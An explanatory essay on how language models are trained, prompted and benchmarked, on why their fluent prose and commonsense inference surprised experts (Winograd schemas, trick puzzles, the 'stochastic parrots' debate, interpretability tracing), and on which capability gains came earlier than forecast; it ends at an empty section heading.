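# Why chatbots' fluent language and intuitive inference surprised experts, and what counts as a capability jump

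## How language models work and how their abilities are tested

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. A chatbot is a language model with further training in holding a conversation. OpenAI built the best-known models of the early 2020s, GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023), and ChatGPT (2022), the chatbot that brought them to the public. In those years, such systems began to write grammatical, coherent prose on almost any subject and to make the kind of inferences that people make intuitively, such as that someone who comes in dripping wet has probably been out in the rain. Most researchers and professional forecasters had expected these abilities later, or from machines of a different design. Knowing how engineers build these models and how the tests behind their scores work helps in judging how large the surprise was.

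### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which can be words, characters or numbers (*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, 2024). For example, a prompt that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* includes the unfinished sentence "George bought some baseball equipment, a ball, a glove, and a". To continue it, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It might give "bat" 60%, "cap" 10% and "piano" almost 0% (illustrative figures). Software then picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the sentence and runs the model again on the longer text. To produce an essay, it repeats this step about a thousand times.

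Nothing earlier in the sentence mentions a bat, so to give "bat" a high probability, the network must have learned something about what baseball players use. This is why a task as simple as predicting the next word can teach a network so much.

Training usually measures how bad a prediction was by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "bat", a model that gave it a 60% probability scores about 0.5, and one that gave it 5% scores about 3. The model's loss is the average of these scores over a large body of text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of about 10.8.

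### Pretraining and scale

Pretraining repeats this exercise over an enormous amount of text. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, likens it to autocomplete. The network reads a text one word at a time and predicts the next word, and the training procedure then adjusts the network slightly so that the word that actually followed would get a higher probability in a similar context. These adjustments change the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, most of them from a filtered crawl of the web and the rest from other web pages, books and English Wikipedia. Nobody programmed rules of grammar or facts about baseball into it.

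Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Kaplan and colleagues give a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, which puts GPT-3's training compute at about 3 × 10²³ operations. GPT-3 has nearly the same design as the first GPT, from 2018, but Bowman estimates that it took roughly 20,000 times as much compute to train. The first GPT could label text but could not generally write coherent passages.

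How much does size buy? Kaplan and colleagues trained models from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as parameters, data or compute grow. For parameters, with plenty of data available, the curve is

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and N_c a constant fitted to the results. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Halving the loss would take some 9,000 times as many parameters, so the returns are dependable but slow. OpenAI later used the same kind of curve to forecast an overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that, according to Bowman, together took about 0.1% of the resources of the full one.

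Scaling laws predict a model's average prediction error, but not which tasks become possible at a given error. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) argues that any one task is such a small part of everything a model can output that performance on it can change sharply while the average barely moves. Researchers dispute how sudden such changes really are. Kaplan's team expected the scaling curve to flatten eventually, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as an empirical model that holds only locally, because the slope differs from one experimental regime to another.

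### Prompting

A pretrained model only continues text, so users get an answer from it by writing text that the answer would naturally continue. Bowman's example is "The translation of 'cat' in French is". The text a user supplies is called the prompt.

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt. In their "few-shot" setting, the model typically received between 10 and 100 solved cases of a task and then one unsolved case, with no change to its parameters. "One-shot" meant a single example, and "zero-shot" meant an instruction alone. The number of examples could change scores considerably, but adding examples did not always raise them. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Their explanation is that nothing in the passage indicates that it must end after exactly one word,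 so the model gives some probability to longer continuations. Several examples make the pattern clear, though a single example is apparently not enough.

The order of the examples in a prompt can also change a model's score. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that reordering the examples moved GPT-3 from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4% on a two-way classification test. A score therefore describes a model and a prompt together. Researchers use the word elicitation for everything they do to draw an ability out of a model: the prompts, tools, surrounding software and computing budget.

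Wei and colleagues introduced step-by-step prompting, or chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes worked examples. In one illustration, a model was asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only a final answer. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, the technique more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and Google PaLM models.

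Writing out the steps seems to help because they come before the answer and become part of the text from which the model continues. When the team had a model print a row of dots in place of the working, the gain vanished, which suggests that the extra computation allowed by more tokens does not explain it. The gain also vanished when the working came after the answer, which counts against the idea that the examples just bring relevant knowledge to the surface.

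The technique improved results only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models produced fluent but illogical working and did worse than they had without it. Ten months earlier, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, had found that models lost accuracy when they wrote out a solution before answering. By 2023, the instruction "Let's think step by step" was enough to make models show their working, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). Developers have since trained models to do this themselves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe these "reasoning systems", which generate intermediate steps before they answer and so use more computing power on each question.

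### From text predictor to chatbot

A purely pretrained model that is given an instruction may well continue the instruction, perhaps by adding further requests, since that is how such a text might go on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into a model that does what the user asks.

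1. Hired contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 further on these demonstrations. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt, from best to worst. The team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings.
3. The team then adjusted the language model by trial and error (reinforcement learning) so that its responses earned higher scores from the reward model.

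Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a helpful few-shot prompt 71% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The judges were OpenAI's own contractors and the prompts came mostly from its customers, so the comparison was not a neutral test of quality. However, a separate group of contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

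Meanwhile, scores fell on several public benchmarks, and the team had to mix pretraining text back in to limit the loss. So a model can become far more useful to its users without growing, even while doing slightly worse on standard tests. Anyone dating a leap in ability has to distinguish gains in usefulness from gains in test scores. This distinction has since become more important because, as Bengio and colleagues report, recent gains come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation when the model is used.

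### What a benchmark score means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a system gets right. Two benchmarks matter especially here because forecasters made dated predictions about both.

MATH contains 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. In a typical problem, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver must find how many different groups of two he can choose. The answer is seven, made up of six pairs of different colors and one pair of yellows. A program compares the final answer with the key and accepts equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2, but it gives no credit for good reasoning if the final answer is wrong. For a rough human comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students an hour to solve 20 of the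 problems without a calculator. A student who dislikes mathematics got 8 right. A three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and made arithmetic errors on the other two.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of broad knowledge with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. One of the easier questions is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23 (the answer is 76). Harder ones include whether a salesman can sue a landowner whose buried explosive injured him in the driveway, and which damaged blood vessel explains a patient's symptoms after surgery. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, and a score of 30% is little evidence of knowledge.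 Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%. The paper's figure for experts, 89.8%, is an estimate from real exam results, with educated guesses where no such results existed. In the original tests, models scored below 7% on MATH and below 50% on MMLU; leading systems now exceed 90% on MMLU.

Such scores are hard to interpret, partly because models can be tested with tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word harness for the code around a model that builds its prompts, processes its answers and calls outside programs. If the harness includes a calculator, the score measures the model and the calculator together. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong answers to word problems and found that 46% had almost correct working, with only a minor error such as a miscalculation. A calculator would correct some of those answers without changing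 the model's reasoning.

Retries have a similar effect. Because software picks tokens partly at random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Suppose a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, each independent of the others. If the tester allows ten attempts and counts any success, the chance of credit rises to 97%. This scoring is fair when someone can easily check each attempt, but misleading otherwise. A milder method, which Wei and colleagues also mention, is to sample many answers and submit the most common one. This needs no checker, but it multiplies the computation required.

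Leaked questions can also distort test results, because a model whose pretraining text included the test may be recalling the answers. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test material from GPT-3's training text, but a bug in their filter let some of it through, and retraining would have cost too much. They judged the effect small on most benchmarks and marked or withheld the results they distrusted. MATH and MMLU both draw on questions that were already freely available online, so leakage is a concern for every later model trained on a crawl of the web. This risk doesn't prove that high scores on them are invalid, but a fresh set of questions provides better evidence.

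The ceiling distorts comparisons as well. A rise from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a model's errors, while a rise from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of them, yet the second looks smaller on a chart. Once the best systems all score near the top, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer show which is better. This happens quickly. Models passed the human score on GLUE, a language test from 2018, within a year of its release, and matched people on its harder successor about a year after that test came out. Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU partly for this reason.

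Even a clean, unsaturated score measures only what the test covers. Ouyang and colleagues sorted a sample of customer prompts by purpose. Almost half were requests for some kind of free writing, and only 3.5% were classification tasks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between test results and usefulness in practice.

The advances of 2020 to 2023 therefore raise three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is which advances surprised which people, judged by what they had predicted. The second is how far a gain must exceed expectations, and on what measure, to count as a jump rather than the continuation of a trend. The third is what such a jump would show about a system's intelligence.

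## Fluent language and intuitive inference

Fluency means producing grammatical, coherent text that suits its context, whether or not it is true. Intuitive inference means reaching a likely conclusion from incomplete information without written steps or explicit rules. A speaker can have one ability without the other, but most people have both, so listeners easily take a fluent speaker for a sound thinker.

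*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a mistake typical of the models of the time: "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Both sentences are good English, but nobody who had understood the first would write the second. The opposite failure would be an English learner who sees a colleague come in dripping wet and says, "Outside is rain, umbrella he forget." The inference is sound despite the poor wording. Anyone testing a chatbot has to decide whether to grade the wording or the inference.

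### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues define *formal* linguistic competence as knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities. One example is long-distance agreement, as in "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", where six words separate the verb from its subject and the nearest noun is singular. Another is the unusual phrase "a beautiful five days in New York", which is grammatical even though "a days" is not. *Functional* linguistic competence is the ability to use language to get things done, which draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, tracking a situation as it changes, and working out what other people believe and want.

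Fluency is roughly formal competence, and intuitive inference is one part of functional competence. The match is loose because writing something that suits its context takes some grasp of that context, and because Mahowald and colleagues split meaning between the two competences. They count the meanings of words and their combinations as formal, and general knowledge of what things are like as functional.

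They base this distinction on evidence from neuroscience. In brain scans, a network of areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. Some people with global aphasia, a severe loss of language that often follows a stroke, can still play chess, do sums and reason about cause and effect. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that the distinction needs more justification, and that abilities that use separate parts of an adult brain may still have developed together. *Large Language Models* (2023) finds the distinction useful whether or not one accepts the neuroscience. That seems right for chatbots. The brain is only an analogy for them, because a network trained on text need not divide up its work as a brain does.

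Progress on the formal side was fast, and few researchers had predicted it. Mahowald and colleagues compare how several models continued the words "The meaning of life is". A network from 2011 wrote "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction" and then became ungrammatical. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, wrote grammatical sentences that made little sense together, including the claim that "people are just machines". GPT-3 and GPT-4 produced paragraphs that a person might have written. Models can also learn good grammar without training on a large part of the web. One model, trained on no more words than a child might hear, picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 86% of the time on a test where people score 89%.

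Functional competence was less consistent. Models could use the pattern "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly, but when told that the syntax was better, they often failed to conclude that the semantics was better too. In another kind of test, one character moves an object while a second is out of the room, and the model must predict where the second will look for it. One group announced that chatbots had mastered such stories, but when another group added simple controls, such as having someone tell the absent character where the object now was, scores fell below chance. These results show why fluent prose was weak evidence of good inference, though they cover models up to GPT-4, and newer models may not fail the same tests.

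### Why a pronoun seemed to need common sense

Researchers had a test of everyday inference in mind long before chatbots. Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis includes the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but it means the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated".

Grammar does not show which noun the pronoun refers to, because both nouns are plural and both versions of the sentence have the same structure. A council has a reason to refuse a permit if it fears violence or if the demonstrators advocate it. The demonstrators' own fear of violence would hardly be a reason to refuse, and a council that advocated violence would have no obvious motive to do so. To get both versions right, a reader apparently has to know something about permits, protests and why officials say no.

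People do all this without noticing. Psychologists call this kind of fast, automatic thinking System 1, and slow, effortful thinking, such as long division, System 2. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that readers use System 1 to work out what the pronoun refers to, before anyone asks them about it, even though the inference seems to require fairly deep commonsense reasoning.

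### Older reasons for expecting it late

The belief that machines would find this hard had several sources, and they did not all fail in the same way.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell. Almost anyone can recognize a friend's face, for example, but almost nobody can state the rule they use. Others later concluded that nobody could program a skill that nobody could spell out. Polanyi's remark about people still looks true, but the conclusion about machines wrongly assumed that someone must put knowledge into words before a machine can acquire it. GPT-3 learned from predicting text, without anyone writing it a rule about councils and permits.

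A subtler version of the worry was that text might not contain common sense, because people seldom write down what everyone knows. Mahowald and colleagues raise this point and cite it as one reason models struggle on commonsense benchmarks. But they also note that a great deal of everyday knowledge is conveyed through language, and that a model trained only on text could in principle acquire much of functional competence. How much common sense text contains is an empirical question.

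Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, attacked the AI research of his day in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that everyday competence depends on seeing what matters in a situation, which people can do because they have a body, a culture and a stake in the outcome. He didn't think applying rules to a stock of facts could explain this competence, since any list of rules needs further rules for when to apply them. His argument held up well as a forecast about hand-written rules. In a later edition, he also doubted that neural networks would generalize as people do unless they shared human needs and a human kind of body. That premise now looks too strong for inferences expressed in words, because networks without bodies make many of them.

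The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. His explanation was that perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought had had very little time to evolve. This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, encouraged the expectation that whatever feels effortless to humans will come late to machines. Language models did not fit that expectation. Mahowald and colleagues report that GPT-3 managed two-digit addition but not three-digit addition, and that GPT-4 still made mistakes on sums with large numbers, while both wrote easy conversational prose. Moravec's own examples were about perception and movement, though, and Kocijan and colleagues still found in 2022 that robots had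 an extremely limited understanding of their surroundings.

Cyc was a major attempt to supply common sense by hand. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984, and his staff spent decades writing everyday facts and rules in formal logic, eventually millions of them. Lenat thought the program needed this explicit knowledge first, and he hoped that with enough of it, the program could learn the rest by reading. Language models acquired most of this common sense by reading, without an explicit store of facts. Their success shows that writing the knowledge by hand was not necessary, though Cyc might still have worked.

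### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed sentence pairs like Winograd's as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In his best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", the program must say what is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

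Levesque tried to exclude questions that a program could answer with simple tricks. He ruled out a pair of sentences about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills cannot be pregnant. He also ruled out a pair about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going fast or slow, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The program received one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a strategy that ignored the changed word, such as always picking the nearest noun, would be right half the time, no better than guessing. Human readers should score close to 100%.

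For years the test seemed too hard for machines. At the only competition, in 2016, six systems tackled 60 pronoun problems and the best got 58%. Most of the others relied on hand-coded knowledge and illustrated its weakness. Their makers had included only what the published examples required, so the systems did no better than chance on new ones. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) gives 57.1% as the first better-than-chance score on the full collection, in 2018. Large pretrained networks, with further training on similar problems, reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% in November, so by this measure machines caught up with people about six months before GPT-3.

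Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's creators and the graduate student who made the first big advance on it, do not think this means that programs have acquired common sense. They identify two mistaken premises. The first was that a program would need commonsense knowledge to resolve the pronouns, because people seem to. The second was that a program that could resolve them would also be able to reason sensibly about other things. Douglas Hofstadter had warned in a 2011 email that clever engineers would find ways to resolve the pronouns without addressing the problem of understanding.

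The team cites a study that supports that reading. Scores dropped significantly after researchers tightened the scoring, removed leftover clues and corrected for material leaking in from the training text. A model might also handle size and containers correctly when choosing a pronoun but fail to use the same fact when planning how to pack a van. The sentences also cover only part of what readers do. In "I hiked for an hour and it tired me out", for example, "it" refers to the hiking, which no noun in the sentence names.

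However, this argument shows only that high scores do not establish common sense, not that the networks lacked it. The study of inflated scores examined models specially trained on such problems, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover the later successes of models without that training. To learn more, researchers had to examine the models' errors.

### Tempting wrong answers

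In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski published an experiment using puzzles that psychologists designed to trigger a quick wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The answer that comes to mind at once is 30 days, but the right answer is 59, because the colony doubles on the last day.

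The team prepared 150 such puzzles of three types so that the models could not rely on recalling the famous originals. They gave the puzzles to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT running GPT-4, and to 455 people, who each received a small selection. The table gives the results for the people and four of the models. "Other" covers evasions, nonsense and errors that the puzzle was not designed to provoke.

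| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie (a smaller GPT-3) | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 (late 2022) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

Models smaller than curie gave the tempting answer less than 5% of the time, because they mostly failed to follow the question. Even curie's correct answers look accidental, because nearly all came from a type of puzzle that can be solved by repeating its most common number. So as the models improved, they first began to make the mistakes people make, and made them more often than people do. ChatGPT then largely stopped making these mistakes.

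Number puzzles might only measure arithmetic, so the researchers added 50 questions that contain a false assumption. The classic example asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah who built the Ark. For each wrong answer, the researchers checked separately whether the model had the relevant fact. GPT-3-davinci-003 missed the false assumption 72% of the time and caught it 18% of the time. ChatGPT caught it 74% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 88% with GPT-4.

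ChatGPT did better partly because it usually wrote out its working, but most of the improvement remained when it answered immediately. Asking the older model to use algebra on the number puzzles had a similar but weaker effect. Its correct answers rose from 5% to 28% and its tempting wrong ones fell from 80% to 29%, though it also made many new mistakes. When the researchers told ChatGPT to give the shortest possible answer with no reasoning, accuracy with GPT-3.5 did not change significantly, and accuracy with GPT-4 fell only seven points, to 88%.

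Size probably doesn't explain the change, since OpenAI had derived the GPT-3.5 version from davinci-003 by further training. The remaining explanations are the further training itself and exposure to similar puzzles. Hagendorff and colleagues showed that exposure can work quickly. On the puzzles solvable by repeating a number, two solved examples in the prompt raised davinci-003's score from 2% to 92%, and on the doubling puzzles seven examples raised it from 12% to 92%. Exposure is a less convincing explanation for the trick questions, which vary much more. OpenAI had not published enough about its training to show which explanation was right.

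Hagendorff and colleagues compared a model writing out its steps to a person using a notepad, and argued that models had no means of deliberating internally. Later models complicate this claim. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 completed "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" with 49 and no written working, and that traces of 21, then 42, then 49 appeared inside the network at successively later stages of the computation. The example involves arithmetic rather than a trick question, and Claude rather than GPT-3.5, but an answer with no visible steps can evidently have several hidden ones. Reasoning systems also write out their working, so a recent chatbot's reply often mixes quick and slow inference.

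### The objection that this is imitation

A sceptic can accept all these scores and still say that the models imitate the text of people who made the inferences. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this case with a thought experiment in 2020. Two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus that knows nothing of life on land taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't give useful help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick and cannot connect the words with the things.

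In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the idea its best-known name, "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that stitch together sequences of words based on how words combined in the training text, without reference to meaning. *Large Language Models* places Bender and Koller's contrast between form and meaning alongside the one between formal and functional competence. Bender and Koller take the stronger position, that training on form alone cannot yield meaning, whereas Mahowald and colleagues say that functional competence may be within reach of models that learn from language.

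The parrot charge combines two claims. The claim about meaning is that a model's words do not refer to anything, because the model has only ever dealt with words. The claim about mechanism is that right answers come from surface patterns in the text, without inference. Scores cannot settle the claim about mechanism, since a right answer looks the same however the model arrived at it. Novel wording cannot settle it either. Mahowald and colleagues cite a finding that most of the five-word sequences GPT-2 wrote were absent from its training text. This rules out wholesale copying, but a new sentence can still follow patterns in the training text.

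### Evidence from inside the models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the mechanism directly in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where they work. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of about 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often match a recognizable concept such as Texas. They then mapped which features drove which others on a given prompt, and checked the map by changing those features in the original model.

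Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered Austin. It could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could have gone from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The map showed a path through Texas, and when the team suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, the model answered Sacramento. A memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not produce that change. But the team also found such a link operating alongside the two-step path, so both explanations were partly right.

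A medical example is closer to everyday intuitive inference, because its conclusion is only probable. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked the model which one other symptom to check for. The model suggested disturbed vision, which is a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not name preeclampsia, but features for it were active, driven mostly by those for pregnancy and blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem, another diagnosis whose features had been active. In a similar case about possible heart trouble, the researchers could not tell whether the model was weighing diagnoses at all.

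The same tools also showed how the model produced a fluent wrong answer. When the team asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Features that lead to an "I can't answer" reply are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the first group even though the model had no correct title to offer, so it gave the most plausible title instead. The parrot theory would predict this kind of error.

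These cases were selected successes, since Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered a small fraction of what the network was doing. They present the cases as proof that a mechanism exists, but the cases don't show how common it is.

The 2026 study came closer to measuring that. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change partway through the network would alter what the model says, now or later:

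J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the network's list of numbers at layer ℓ (one stage of its computation) for the word at position t, and h_final,t′ is the list from which it computes its output at that position or a later one. E is an average over a thousand varied prompts. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves, for each word in the vocabulary, a pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. Researchers can then look for a word's pattern when the model is not producing that word.

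For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" appeared, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The team also tested whether the "spider" pattern simply contained a trace of "8", in which case swapping the concept and swapping the answer should have taken effect at the same depth. Swaps of the unspoken concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%.

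Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a single edit replacing France with China that changed the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency. Such swaps were less reliable in the fuller test, which covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. They succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength, most often for countries and least often for numbers. In many of the failures, the lens, a tool that looks for single words, had barely detected the original concept. The model may handle those cases by another route, or it may represent the concepts in a way that a search for single words misses.

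Another experiment suppressed the strongest of these patterns throughout the middle layers. The model still wrote fluently, classified the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. On the two-step questions, heavy suppression cut accuracy from close to perfect to near zero. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) had asked whether models separate these two kinds of competence, because models that don't might need different designs or training. The experiment did not divide tasks that way. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions on law or medicine, which test functional competence, but its translation, largely a linguistic skill, fell below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The experiment separated well-practiced operations from those that assemble something new, which is closer to the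 distinction between System 1 and System 2 than to the one between language and thought. Much intuitive inference may therefore belong with the automatic processing that the lens does not explain.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one company's study of its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on a model with public parameters, which is a start on independent checking.

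The tracing work is evidence against the claim that right answers come only from surface patterns. In the cases traced, the model reached its answer through a concept that was not in the prompt, and changing that concept changed the answer to match. It is still unknown how often this happens in ordinary use, and how often the model relies on a shortcut instead. The claim about meaning is harder to test with these methods. An octopus that had read enough messages might also develop an internal pattern for "bear", linked to patterns for claws and danger, and it would pass a swap test without ever having met a bear. Whether it could give useful advice is a separate question. Bender and Koller's octopus had only two islanders' messages to learn from, whereas a chatbot's training text includes much of what people have written about bears, sticks and how to escape.

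## Which abilities researchers did not expect

Language models surprised researchers with their fluent prose and quick inference. Between 2019 and 2023, they also surprised researchers by learning tasks from a few examples, writing short programs, explaining jokes and drawing pictures with graphics code. An outcome surprises someone who had thought it was unlikely, which can happen in four ways.

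An ability can be unexpected because it comes earlier than people predicted, because it comes before something that seemed easier, or because of the method that produced it, for instance more data and computing power when people were waiting for a new algorithm. Someone may also find an ability in a finished model that nobody had thought about. "Unexpected" is a little loose for this last case, since a person who never considered an outcome gave it no probability, low or otherwise.

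The table sorts the best-known cases by the kind of surprise that fits them best.

| Ability | Early demonstration | What people had expected | Kind of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a task from examples in the prompt | GPT-2 (2019), badly; GPT-3 (2020), well | A purpose-built design, or separate training for each task | Method |
| Writing code | GPT-3 (2020) | Simple algorithms by about 2026 | Timing, discovery |
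| Better answers from step-by-step prompting | Published in January 2022 | Lower accuracy, judging by tests in 2021 | Discovery |
| Explaining jokes | PaLM (2022) | A late sign of human-level intelligence | Order |
| Tracing a program's execution | ChatGPT (2022) | No known forecast | Discovery |
| Doing well in professional exams | GPT-4 (2023) | Slower progress on exam-style questions | Timing |
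| Drawing in TikZ, a graphics language | GPT-4 (2023) | No known forecast | Discovery |

### Earlier than expected

Surprises about timing are the easiest to check because some researchers recorded their forecasts. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, surveyed machine-learning experts in 2016 and again in mid-2022. *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, compares their answers with what happened. The 2016 group expected machines to be able to write Python code for algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, in about 2026, but models could do it in 2021. The 2022 group expected it to take years before an AI could write an essay for a high-school history class, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 arrived within months.

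GPT-4's exam results are another example, though the evidence of surprise is indirect. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that the model had scored in around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in around the bottom tenth. GPT-4 also got 86.4% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, close to the estimated 89.8% for experts. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy, had predicted slower progress on MMLU, but that forecast did not cover the bar exam.

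### More data in place of a new method

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, traces learning from examples in a prompt back to GPT-2. In Amodei and Midha's *Improving AI* (2023), a conversation with an investor, he describes a prompt with five English sentences and their French translations, followed by a sixth English sentence. The model answered in French, but the translation was terrible, almost worse than looking up each word in a dictionary. Some people saw only a bad translation bot, while Amodei and his colleagues were more impressed that the model had picked up the pattern at all and expected a larger network to do it better.

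GPT-3 was that larger network, more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. Gwern Branwen points out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020, edited since) that nobody had designed it to learn from examples. Many researchers at the time assumed that this flexibility would need complicated architectures and clever algorithms. GPT-3 gained it from an old, simple design trained on more text with more computing power.

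Some people were unimpressed by GPT-3. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, Gwern recalls "much scoffing" about the waste of training such a huge model for moderate gains on benchmarks. Gwern is a strong advocate of scaling and may overstate how widespread the scoffing was, but his explanation is plausible. The standard scores gave little hint of how varied and inventive GPT-3's writing was, so anyone who read only the results missed much of what was new. By contrast, Deep Ganguli, a computer scientist at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine for *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) that he dropped what he was doing because GPT-3 could solve problems without any task-specific training.

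When Hendrycks and colleagues released the MATH benchmark in 2021, they said that, if trends continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms and not just scale, according to Planned Obsolescence. Google's Minerva scored 50% on the benchmark in June 2022. Their expectation was not entirely wrong, because Minerva did not rely on scale alone. It was a version of PaLM with further training on mathematical text, and it wrote out its working. But the underlying method was still next-word prediction with a large network.

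### Essays before arithmetic

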